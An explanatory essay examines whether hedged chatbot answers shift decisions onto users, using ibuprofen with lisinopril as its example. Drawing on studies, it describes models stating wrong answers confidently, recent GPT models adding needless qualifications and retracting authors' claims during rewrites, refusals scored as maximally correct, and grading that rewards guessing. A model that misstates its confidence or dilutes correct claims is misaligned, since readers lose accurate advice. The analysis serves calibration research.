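# Hedged AI answers and who ends up making the decision

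## What a hedged answer is and what is claimed about it

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, often qualify the advice they give. They add that something "may not apply to you", display a notice that they can make mistakes, suggest seeing a doctor or a lawyer, or list the options without recommending one. Critics claim that such answers leave the decision to the user, who follows the model's suggestion anyway, and that nobody is held responsible when it goes wrong.

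For example, a person who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take this week for a sore back.

The official advice is cautious and depends on who is asking. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). RemedyRepack's *LISINOPRIL tablets, for oral use* (2026), a US prescribing label, warns that NSAIDs can harm kidney function, usually reversibly, in people who are elderly, have weak kidneys or take a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water). NSAIDs may also weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure. The *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* from the FDA, the US drug regulator, lists high blood pressure alone as a reason to ask a doctor before use. *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a page from Britain's National Health Service, suggests trying paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) first.

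Kidneys filter blood under pressure, and NSAIDs, diuretics and drugs like lisinopril can each lower that pressure. NSAIDs stop the small vessels leading into the filter from widening, drugs like lisinopril widen the vessels leading out, and diuretics reduce the volume of blood. *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026) compared periods on and off these drugs within each of 92,880 Japanese patients who had suffered a sudden kidney injury. Injuries were 3.3 times as frequent in periods on NSAIDs alone as in periods on none of the drugs. Adding a drug like lisinopril made no significant difference, while NSAIDs together with diuretics carried the greatest risk of any pair. The patients had a median age of 79 and the study left out as-needed prescriptions, so it is a rough guide for a 45-year-old who buys a packet at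 the supermarket. Still, it suggests asking first whether the person also takes a diuretic.

A chatbot could answer in at least six ways:

| Kind of answer | Example | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | "Take paracetamol for your back this week, not ibuprofen." | Finding out why, and what to do if paracetamol fails |
| Recommendation with a stated condition | "Try paracetamol first. If it fails, the smallest dose of ibuprofen that works is an option for a few days, unless you take a diuretic, have kidney disease or are 60 or over. Then ask a doctor first." | Checking three facts about themselves |
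| Hedged recommendation | "Paracetamol may be the safer choice, but I'm not sure." | Guessing what the doubt is about and whether it matters |
| Considerations without a verdict | "Ibuprofen can weaken blood-pressure drugs and affect the kidneys. Age, dose and other medicines matter. Paracetamol is an alternative." | Weighing all of this and choosing |
| Recommendation with a standing disclaimer | "Take paracetamol for your back this week, not ibuprofen. AI can make mistakes. This is not medical advice." | Working out whether the notice has any bearing on this answer |
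| Referral or refusal | "Please ask your doctor or pharmacist", or "I can't advise on combining medicines." | The whole decision, and getting hold of someone who can help |

The plain recommendation, the hedged one and the one with the disclaimer all point to paracetamol. They differ only in how much doubt they express, and neither the hedge nor the disclaimer makes clear what the doubt is about. The conditional answer is no more certain, but it ties its doubt to things the user knows or can check, namely their age and their other tablets. It is also more permissive than the packet, which would refer this person to a doctor because of high blood pressure alone, so a chatbot that did the same could hardly be called too cautious on this question.

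All six answers also omit the question of whether the sore back could be a symptom of kidney failure. The NHS's *Lisinopril* page lists kidney failure among the drug's uncommon but serious side effects, with lower back pain as one possible symptom. Most sore backs have a less serious cause, but the question is worth asking, and saying "I'm not sure" doesn't raise it. Of the six answers, only the referral gives someone else the chance to ask.

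### What counts as a hedge

A hedge is wording that weakens a particular statement, such as "this may be" or "I'm not sure, but". A disclaimer is a general, standing notice that the output may be wrong or is not professional advice. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), disclaimers alert users that any response may need checking but do not specify which ones do. A referral is advice to take the question to someone else, and a refusal declines all or part of the request.

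Researchers define hedging differently. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines hedging language narrowly, as words or phrases that soften a statement ("somewhat", "possibly"). *Jagged Judges* (2026) also counts opposing arguments and caveats, and scores refusal separately, on a five-step scale that distinguishes declining while offering something useful from simply declining. The list of considerations about ibuprofen is a hedged answer under the wider definition but might contain no hedges under the narrower one. Two studies can therefore report quite different hedging rates for the same model just because their definitions differ.

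Hedged answers also differ in what they are uncertain about, and this difference matters more. Whether ibuprofen will harm this person's kidneys is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it with certainty, and part of the answer depends on what other medicines the person takes. A model can ask about those or state what it has assumed. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of errors and overconfidence in language models, included questions that lacked needed context. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but when they attempted an answer, only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) first stated an assumption or noted the missing context.

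Now suppose a doctor has ruled out any danger to the kidneys, and the remaining downside of ibuprofen is slightly higher blood pressure for a few days. Whether a better night's sleep is worth that depends on how much the person minds the pain and how much they mind the higher reading on the monitor, so more medical research would not settle it.

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this kind of question into a formula. Its example is whether a company should prioritise profit or employee well-being, and it scores each option *a* as a weighted sum:

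V(*a*) = β₁ · FinancialReturn(*a*) + β₂ · EmployeeWelfare(*a*) + β₃ · LongTermSustainability(*a*)

The question does not give the weights β, so a model that names a winner has picked them itself. In the paper's scoring, a refusal or a request for clarification gets full marks for correctness and lack of bias, but zero for decisiveness.

The choice is less stark than that zero implies. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) studied models that recommend one option to two people with conflicting tastes. When the researchers' instructions let the users decide how to combine their preferences, the models typically showed the outcome of each method and asked the users to choose one. The paper calls this structured deferral. When both users had the same favourite, the models mostly went back to recommending it, so they were not simply avoiding a recommendation.

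### The claim in four links

Two recent papers come close to stating the full claim. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) argues that notices that a system "may make mistakes" can keep formal responsibility in place while people go on relying on the system in practice. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, argue that people now take health, money and relationship problems to an adviser behind which no human is straightforwardly answerable. Both are arguments, not tests. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

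Link 1: Models hedge more than their uncertainty warrants.

Link 2: The hedge passes the judgment to the user.

Link 3: The user follows the model anyway.

Link 4: No one is then responsible for the result.

A user who makes the judgment that a hedge leaves to them is not just following the model, and if they do just follow it, nobody has made that judgment. The claim therefore holds only if the user becomes the decision-maker in name, and perhaps takes on the worry that goes with it, while the model's suggestion still determines what happens. This position is coherent, but it means that evidence of users working hard over a hedged answer counts partly against the claim as well as for it.

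Judging whether models hedge too much requires knowing how often they are wrong. Calibration is the match between how sure a system sounds and how often it is right. The claim that models over-hedge would gain support if hedged answers were right as often as unhedged ones, or if models added caveats that their material didn't support. It would fail if hedges were concentrated in wrong answers, and fail badly if most wrong answers had no hedge at all. The evidence so far is mixed. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, which looks like too little hedging.

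Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found the opposite on a different task. They asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review, then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the text the model received. In paragraphs analysing results, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra wrote 1.30 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the original paragraphs. When asked only to polish, it added almost none. The result may not carry over to advising a person with a sore back. But the two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that the problem may be where models hedge rather than how much.

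The claim that a hedge passes the judgment on to the reader is about decision burden, which is the work and strain of judging the facts, weighing what matters, choosing, and living with the result. The claim would hold if people given a hedged answer spent longer checking and deciding, or found it harder, than people given a plain answer of the same quality. It would fail if the hedge created no extra work, either because readers skimmed past it or because it showed them exactly what to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, write that "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it". In their first study, 12 people marked doubtful passages in long model answers, and sometimes could not tell whether they doubted a passage. The sample was small, and the participants were supplying the doubts themselves.

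The useful terms for the third link are over-reliance (following advice when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). The link would hold if people accepted wrong advice as often with a hedge as without one. It would be refuted if hedges made people reject wrong answers and keep right ones. A drop in overall agreement would not be enough, because people might be rejecting good advice along with bad. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking, is a reason to expect over-reliance even when answers are hedged, but experimental results are mixed. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that first-person hedges reduced over-reliance without eliminating it, whereas *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbot advice, found that tentative phrasing made little difference to how users saw the chatbot.

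The last link, the claim that there is a responsibility gap, is the boldest. A responsibility gap is a situation in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. This goes much further than saying that a company avoided paying. It would gain support if courts rejected claims against every party, or if people asked to divide the blame could find no one who deserved it. It would fail if someone regularly got the blame, even if it was the wrong person.

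Companies' terms of service do assign the risk to someone. Anthropic's terms, quoted in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), assign it to the user by putting use of the service "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK". According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, courts and tribunals have held the organisation or professional involved responsible for AI errors, with or without a disclaimer. So the user bears the loss if the terms hold, and the company or professional bears it if a court sets them aside. The claim that no one is responsible is true only where both routes fail. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asks mock jurors about the fault of the user, the victim and the company that deployed the AI. One of its grounds for blame is a duty to prevent the harm, which can arise from a prior warning. A hedge might count as such a warning against a user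 who ignored it.

No published study appears to test all four links together. The nearest is probably *But it sounded confident*, which examined accuracy, tone and disclaimers and how users responded to them, but draws no conclusions about blame. In a joint test, researchers would put the ibuprofen question to people and give them answers that differ only in their hedging, from a model with a known error rate. They would then record what each person took and ask outsiders who was at fault in the bad cases. Without such a test, the claim rests on separate experiments with different people and tasks. Those experiments could support each link without showing that all four usually hold together. If each link held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in about one case in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

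### The case for hedging

People who defend hedged answers appeal first to honesty, since a flat answer misreports doubtful evidence. When a question depends on the user's values, *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* argues that a conditional answer or even a refusal can be the correct response rather than an evasion. Hedges may also protect people. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw first-person hedges got more medical questions right.

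Hedging is also said to protect the user's right to choose. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compares chatbots with traditional oracles, whose ambiguous pronouncements left interpretation to the person consulting them. A confident, specific answer to a personal question leaves much less room for interpretation and may cut short thinking the person needed to do. The paper also raises the concern that if very many people defer to the same few systems on such questions, the companies that run those systems gain a great deal of influence over what people value.

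*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how AI use can disempower people, contains a prompt that illustrates advice without hedges. It directs a model to hand down moral verdicts, take the user's side unequivocally, and skip clarifying questions, alternatives and any suggestion that the choice is the user's own. A model that obeyed it would lighten the user's burden of deciding, but because it asked no clarifying questions, it would not learn whether the person with the sore back was taking a diuretic.

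The defence works better for some hedges than for others. "Unless you take a diuretic" is honest, protects the people most at risk, and doesn't change who makes the choice. "I'm not sure" may also be honest, but it gives a person on lisinopril nothing to check and no reason to prefer one painkiller to the other.

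## Why models hedge and how often they do

How often a chatbot hedges depends on the ratings and tests that developers use in training, the rules that companies write for their models, and the wording of the request. Some of these factors penalise an honest "I'm not sure", while others lead to unnecessary qualifications.

### What training rewards

A chatbot starts as a base model that learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If the people comparing answers dislike "I'm not sure", the chatbot learns to leave it out, whether or not the doubt was justified.

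Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a dislike of this kind in public data sets of such choices. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The gap is small, but an open reward model trained on this data had a much stronger bias. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for replies that stressed their certainty and −1.86 for replies that expressed uncertainty.

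The same study also compared models before and after RLHF. Base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and the pattern reversed after RLHF. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study is better evidence of how models came to state things without hedging than of how a model released this autumn behaves.

Tests of knowledge can have a similar effect. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it never loses by guessing. On a question with four options, even a blind guess is worth a quarter of a point. If the test instead deducts *c* points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only when

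*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A developer who picks models by a score that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers will tend to pick models that guess.

This argument is about abstaining, though, and applies less well to hedging. If the grader looks only at the letter, "It's probably B" earns the same mark as "It's B", so the test neither penalizes hedging nor rewards a model for hedging on the right questions.

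### Company rules and legal caution

Companies also write down how they want their models to answer. OpenAI does this mainly in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the harm from errors such as a wrong medication dose, along with giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

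OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its instructions, and the lowest-ranked, called guidelines, can be overridden by anything in the conversation that implies the user wants something else. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed the headings of the February 2025 version with their ranks. "Express uncertainty" was a guideline. "Provide information without giving regulated advice" was two levels higher, where a business building on the model could change it but an ordinary user could not. On paper, a user can get the model to stop saying "I'm not sure" more easily than they can get tailored legal advice.

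OpenAI says it keeps many rules at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic, and it treats needless caveats as a defect. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", in response to user feedback. A model could reduce both caveats and overly declarative phrasing by moving its caveats to the statements that need them, although fixing one problem can easily worsen the other. The August 2026 revision of the Spec added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

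These documents are evidence of what OpenAI wants, but its models may behave differently. The October 2025 Spec says that production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced a set of tests to measure how well models follow the Spec.

Another rule may explain some of the answers that list considerations and stop. In describing the Spec, OpenAI says models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". This rule permits an answer without a recommendation but hardly requires one. A model could satisfy it by setting out the facts about ibuprofen and blood pressure, or equally well by recommending paracetamol and explaining why.

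Fear of liability is harder to trace. One of the three aims at the start of the October 2025 Spec includes protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", but that aim covers the whole document and doesn't show that a lawyer was behind any particular caveat. The legal wording is much plainer in the terms that customers accept. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI forbids customers to use its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. The article describes such disclaimers as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift the liability burden, though courts may or may not accept the shift.

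In autumn 2025 a rumour spread that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical and legal advice because of this clause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported that earlier versions of the policy already included the line about licensed advice, and that the October 29 update only unified the rules across OpenAI's products. A company can protect itself in its terms of service without changing how its chatbot answers medical questions, though critics of hedging tend to conflate the two.

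### What happens when a business tells a model to hedge

A business that builds on a model can still introduce legal caution into the model's answers by adding a standing instruction to be careful. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in *One Token Away from Collapse*. It told the model to avoid "definitive or absolute claims" and to use words such as "may", "might" and "evidence suggests" instead of stating facts directly. It set no limit on length or detail.

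The researchers gave two small open models 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail, with and without the instruction. GPT-4o then rated each pair of answers side by side for comprehensiveness. The hedged answers scored 26.4% lower for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.8% lower for Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o rated the ordinary answer higher in 95% of the Llama pairs and all of the Qwen pairs.

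The result suggests that answers full of "may" leave out facts as well as weakening the wording. Doubt probably has little to do with it, because instructions unrelated to uncertainty also damaged the answers. Qwen lost 40.4% when told not to open with phrases like "Certainly!" and 71% when told not to use commas. When the researchers let the models write freely first and then rewrite without commas or without the word "the", the answers recovered much of their length. The models could therefore write full answers under these constraints but didn't do so on the first attempt. This two-step method would probably also work with the hedging instruction, but the researchers did not test that.

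The test's measure of "helpfulness" was a score for comprehensiveness. Ratings of usefulness moved almost in step with that score in the main experiments, but a longer answer isn't always a better one. Ten human evaluators confirmed the losses from banned words and punctuation but did not rate the hedging condition. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the finding gives a business good reason to test a blanket hedging instruction before using it, and to compare the answers side by side. In the experiments on words and punctuation, scoring Llama's answers one at a time showed an average loss of only 3.5%, while comparing them side by side showed a loss of 23.4%.

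Microsoft more sensibly advises product designers to ask engineers how precise and how confident a system is, and then to choose between words like "is" and "may" accordingly. It warns against both overly certain and overly uncertain language. A blanket instruction to hedge skips the check with engineers and produces the same "may" for a drug interaction that every pharmacist knows and for one that researchers still dispute.

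### Defensive writing in recent GPT models

The most detailed evidence of over-hedging comes from the peer-review experiment by Liao and colleagues. Its 77 paragraphs came from 20 papers that appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had shaped the originals. Each of the twelve models received only the paragraph and a note on where in the paper it came from.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then labelled every sentence with the author's identity hidden. Three kinds of sentence counted as ungrounded qualifications: statements that the results do not show something, doubts absent from the source, and vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings".

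The labelling model also checked how the rewrite changed each of the authors' claims. It labelled a claim as softened if the rewrite weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if, according to the rewrite, the claim did not hold as originally stated. The table gives the rate of ungrounded qualifications in paragraphs that analyse results, and the share of claims softened or retracted across all paragraphs.

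| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.48 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
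| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

The rate of ungrounded qualifications jumps with GPT-5.5, and GPT-6-astra adds one every 77 words. The GPT versions from 5.1 on ran with high reasoning effort, which makes them harder to compare with the older ones. But GPT-5.2 also ran that way and stayed close to the originals, so the setting alone can't explain the rise. Ability alone can't explain it either, because Claude Opus 5.5 added so little.

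A qualification with no basis in the paragraph might still be correct, because authors do overclaim. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from rewrites in which GPT-6-astra had been asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The labelling model had marked 46 of these claims as retracted. Both students agreed that the rewrite had changed 48 of the 58 claims. They both judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary, and disagreed or gave other verdicts on the rest. Both called only 18 of the changes retractions, which suggests that the retraction rates in the table are too high. Those 18 retractions were mostly justified. Both students considered 13 of them warranted and one unnecessary, and none concerned a claim that both thought the paper supported.

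The added qualifications did worse. The students judged 60 of them, most written by GPT-6-astra and the rest by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students found 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification was true but of no use to a careful reader, often because the authors had already hedged the claim.

Liao and colleagues also varied the request to see what led the models to add qualifications. Asking only for polish did not have this effect in any model, even when the prompt mentioned a top conference. Asking the model to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect than asking it to address the reviewer's likely concerns, so high stakes alone were not the trigger. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of review, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many qualifications as it did with the standard review prompt, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added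 just as many. Being asked to check claims seems to matter most, with the prospect of a critic adding to the effect.

The researchers then had models write a review of a paragraph and revise the paragraph in response. After one round, the three GPT versions in this test had retracted between 11% and 25% of the original claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. One paper had claimed that a network was more stable, and the revision read "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". The test's design explains some of these retractions, since the models were told to respond to the criticism and could not run new experiments, but Claude had the same instructions.

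The way answers are graded may help explain why models hedge. Two AI reviewers gave higher scores to the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns than to the polished ones. When the researchers deleted only the ungrounded qualifications from the higher-scoring rewrites, overall scores fell by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale and soundness scores by 1.12. The drop may partly reflect lost content, because it was larger where the deletions were longer. Still, these reviewers gave cautious text higher scores, whereas the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested gave it lower ones. A chatbot trained to score well with such reviewers would probably learn to qualify everything. Liao and colleagues could not see how OpenAI trained GPT-6-astra, so nobody outside the company can say whether this happened.

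Four PhD students read polished and defensive versions of 20 paragraphs by GPT-6-astra, each seeing only one version of any paragraph. They rated the effort of reading at 3.60 out of 7 for the defensive versions and 2.55 for the polished ones, and thought the writer sounded less certain in the defensive ones. They answered every comprehension question correctly with either version, so the extra qualifications did not hide the main points. Four readers is a very small sample, and all of them were specialists.

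### The decline of medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that the share of answers to medical questions that carried a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for a model released in 2022 to 0.97% for models released in 2025. This is the opposite of what would be expected if fear of lawsuits were making chatbots more and more guarded.

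The researchers compiled 500 questions from popular web searches and health sites, with 100 in each of five areas: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 language models each question three times. The years in the headline figure are therefore the years the models were released, not the years they were tested.

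The starting point of the decline is less reliable than it looks. Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022, and its average depends heavily on mental health, where 80.7% of its answers had a disclaimer. The other four areas average 12.7%. In medication safety, which would include a question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, the rate was 0.3%, so it had almost no room to fall.

The decline was also uneven. The yearly averages were 12.4% for 2023 and 7.5% for 2024, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers in 2024. If that year's nine models are weighted equally, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 6.4 of the 7.5 percentage points, and the other eight average about 1.3%. Most companies' models had therefore nearly stopped adding disclaimers by 2024, a year earlier than the averages suggest. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none, Claude 3.7 Sonnet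 included them in 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 2.1%.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for answers about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays. The results for written questions are more consistent and deserve more weight.

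The researchers counted a disclaimer only when an answer stated that the model was not a medical professional, in words such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They did not count referrals such as "I suggest you consult your physician" or ordinary hedges like "this may be", so the results would not show whether chatbots had replaced disclaimers with referrals over the same period. The researchers also reached the models through the programming interface that developers use, so they would have missed any notice that a company prints on the chat page around the answer. Some of the lost disclaimers may have moved there or into the terms of service, where they still protect the company without interrupting the user.

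The reason the disclaimers disappeared is uncertain. For medical images, models with more accurate diagnoses added fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), which might mean that developers became less cautious as their models improved. But newer models tend to be more accurate and to add fewer disclaimers, so the correlation could arise even if neither change caused the other. The companies have not published what they changed. In its 2026 release notes, OpenAI describes a reduction in caveats as an improvement, which fits the trend.

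The count is also getting old. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.5, its newest model in the study, for retirement from ChatGPT in June 2026. The closest thing to a 2026 measurement is *Wrong with Confidence*, which covers hedges rather than disclaimers and found no hedge in three-quarters of wrong answers.

### How answers can be over-hedged and under-hedged at once

A model can hedge as often as it makes mistakes and still put most of its hedges on correct answers. Suppose it gives 100 answers, gets 20 wrong, and hedges 20. If only 5 of the hedged answers are wrong, the model has hedged 15 correct answers unnecessarily and given 15 wrong ones without a hedge. Critics will call the model timid or reckless depending on which of these two groups they read, and they will be right about the answers they read.

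Whether models hedge too much or too little also depends on the kind of request. Over-hedging is best documented when someone asks a recent GPT model to check claims or prepare them for criticism, and when a business instructs a model to hedge everything. Under-hedging is best documented for direct questions with a right answer. The first part of the claim, that models hedge more than their uncertainty warrants, is therefore false as a general statement about chatbots.

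The question about ibuprofen and lisinopril is more like a direct question than a manuscript under review. On present evidence, the person with the sore back has more reason to worry that a chatbot will confidently recommend a painkiller without mentioning diuretics than that it will give too many caveats.

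## How much a hedge tells the reader about error

A hedge is a useful warning only if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Even then, whether the reader should act on the warning depends on how serious a mistake would be and how hard the answer is to check.

### How researchers measure whether words track errors

Calibration is simplest to measure when a model gives a number. If it puts its confidence at 70% on 100 questions, about 70 of those answers should be right. Words need an extra step, because researchers must first give each phrase a number, usually the average confidence that people read into it. They then group the answers with similar numbers and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) use in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*:

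ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, and *n* is the total. If a model's "probably" answers sound 70% sure but are right only half the time, that group has a gap of 20 points. The ECE averages these gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

A low ECE doesn't make a hedge useful, though. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and begins every answer with "probably", which its readers take to mean 70%. Its ECE is zero, but the word doesn't help them tell a right answer from a wrong one.

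Researchers measure that with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A model whose wrong answers all sounded less sure than its right ones would score 1. The model that always begins with "probably" scores 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin.

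### The hedges of five open models

*Wrong with Confidence* is the most direct recent test of the hedges that models add without being asked. It registered its hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. The study put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download: two of Google's Gemma models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super.

Each question had a complete version and an incomplete one that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" On 33.7% of the incomplete questions, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer. They guessed on the rest.

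The models attempted 1,169 answers across both forms, and about 200 of them contained a hedge, based on the study's percentages. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. A hedge was therefore a warning sign, but a weak one, since more than a third of hedged answers were right.

The AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance, mainly because most answers were unhedged. Only 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones had a hedge, so if you draw one of each, about 70% of the time either both have a hedge or neither does.

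Readers also could not tell from the hedges when a model was guessing at what the question meant. Errors rose from 39.1% of attempted answers on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones. The share of wrong answers that contained a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These error rates are much higher than a user of a leading chatbot should expect. Half the prompts had key information missing, 14 of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, and the researchers tested none of the leading closed models. The test may also have discouraged hedging, because the instructions asked for concise answers and the models ran with little or no reasoning. The raters didn't count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, so some of the errors rated as unhedged did contain a mild warning. Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its wrong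 answers unhedged, compared with 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

### When a hedge should change what the reader does

Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the error. A reader who checks pays *c*. A reader who doesn't check loses *L* whenever the answer is wrong. Checking is therefore the better choice on average when

P(wrong | wording) · *L* > *c*, or equivalently P(wrong | wording) > *c*/*L*,

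where P(wrong | wording) is the chance that an answer with that wording is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* this was 0.640 with a hedge and 0.402 without one. If a check costs less than 40.2% of the loss, the reader should check every answer. If it costs more than 64.0%, the reader should check none. The hedge changes the best action only when the cost lies between those two figures.

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer wastes 100 minutes. The table gives the average minutes lost per answer at the study's overall error rate of about 44%.

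| Cost of a check | Check nothing | Check everything | Check only hedged answers | Check only wrong answers (a perfect warning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 44.3 | 25.0 | 37.6 | 11.1 |
| 50 minutes | 44.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 22.2 |
| 70 minutes | 44.3 | 70.0 | 45.3 | 31.0 |

The hedge helps only in the middle row, where it saves 2.4 minutes per answer compared with checking nothing. A perfect warning would save about 22. When a check takes 25 minutes, a reader who checks only the hedged answers does worse than one who checks everything, because they assume that answers without a hedge are correct. People may well make this assumption. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62% when the system hedged according to its own uncertainty.

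A notice attached to every answer doesn't help in any row, because it appears on right and wrong answers alike. The chance of error given the notice is 44.3%, the same as without it, and the reader's best choice still takes 25, 44.3 and 44.3 minutes. A notice that the model "can make mistakes" could correct a reader's belief that it never does, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong or which answers to check.

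A more accurate model would move the range in which hedges matter. If a model were wrong only 5% of the time but still hedged 24.7% of its wrong answers and 11.1% of its right ones, its hedged answers would be wrong 10.5% of the time and its unhedged ones 4.3%. Suppose also that the person on lisinopril takes 10 minutes to ask a pharmacist and would lose 200 minutes on average by acting on wrong advice about ibuprofen, because most people who take the wrong painkiller come to no harm. Asking is then worthwhile if the answer has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This person should always ask the pharmacist when using the five models in the study, but only after a hedged answer when using the more accurate one.

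The rule assumes that a check catches every error, that all checks cost the same and all errors do the same damage, that the reader cares only about the average loss, and that they know how often each kind of answer is wrong. The first of these is easy to relax. If a check catches only a share *d* of errors, it is worth making when

P(wrong | wording) · *d* · *L* > *c*.

With *d* = 0.5, the range in which the hedge matters falls to 20.1%–32.0% of the loss. The 25-minute check was worth making on every answer but is now worth making only on hedged ones, and the 50-minute check is never worth making.

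Knowing the error rates is a harder requirement to meet because chatbots don't come with figures for how often their hedged answers are wrong. Readers have to judge from the wording alone.

### Closed models

Tao and colleagues tested closed models on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. They trained a small model on people's ratings to turn hedged sentences into confidence scores, and counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.504 when asked plain questions, where 0.5 is chance, so its wording gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.616.

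An instruction to hedge when unsure raised Claude Sonnet 4's score to 0.818 but GPT-5's only to 0.528. With a request for numerical confidence instead, GPT-5's score rose to 0.723, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 0.492. Both models could therefore give some indication of which answers were doubtful, but Tao and colleagues had to ask each one differently.

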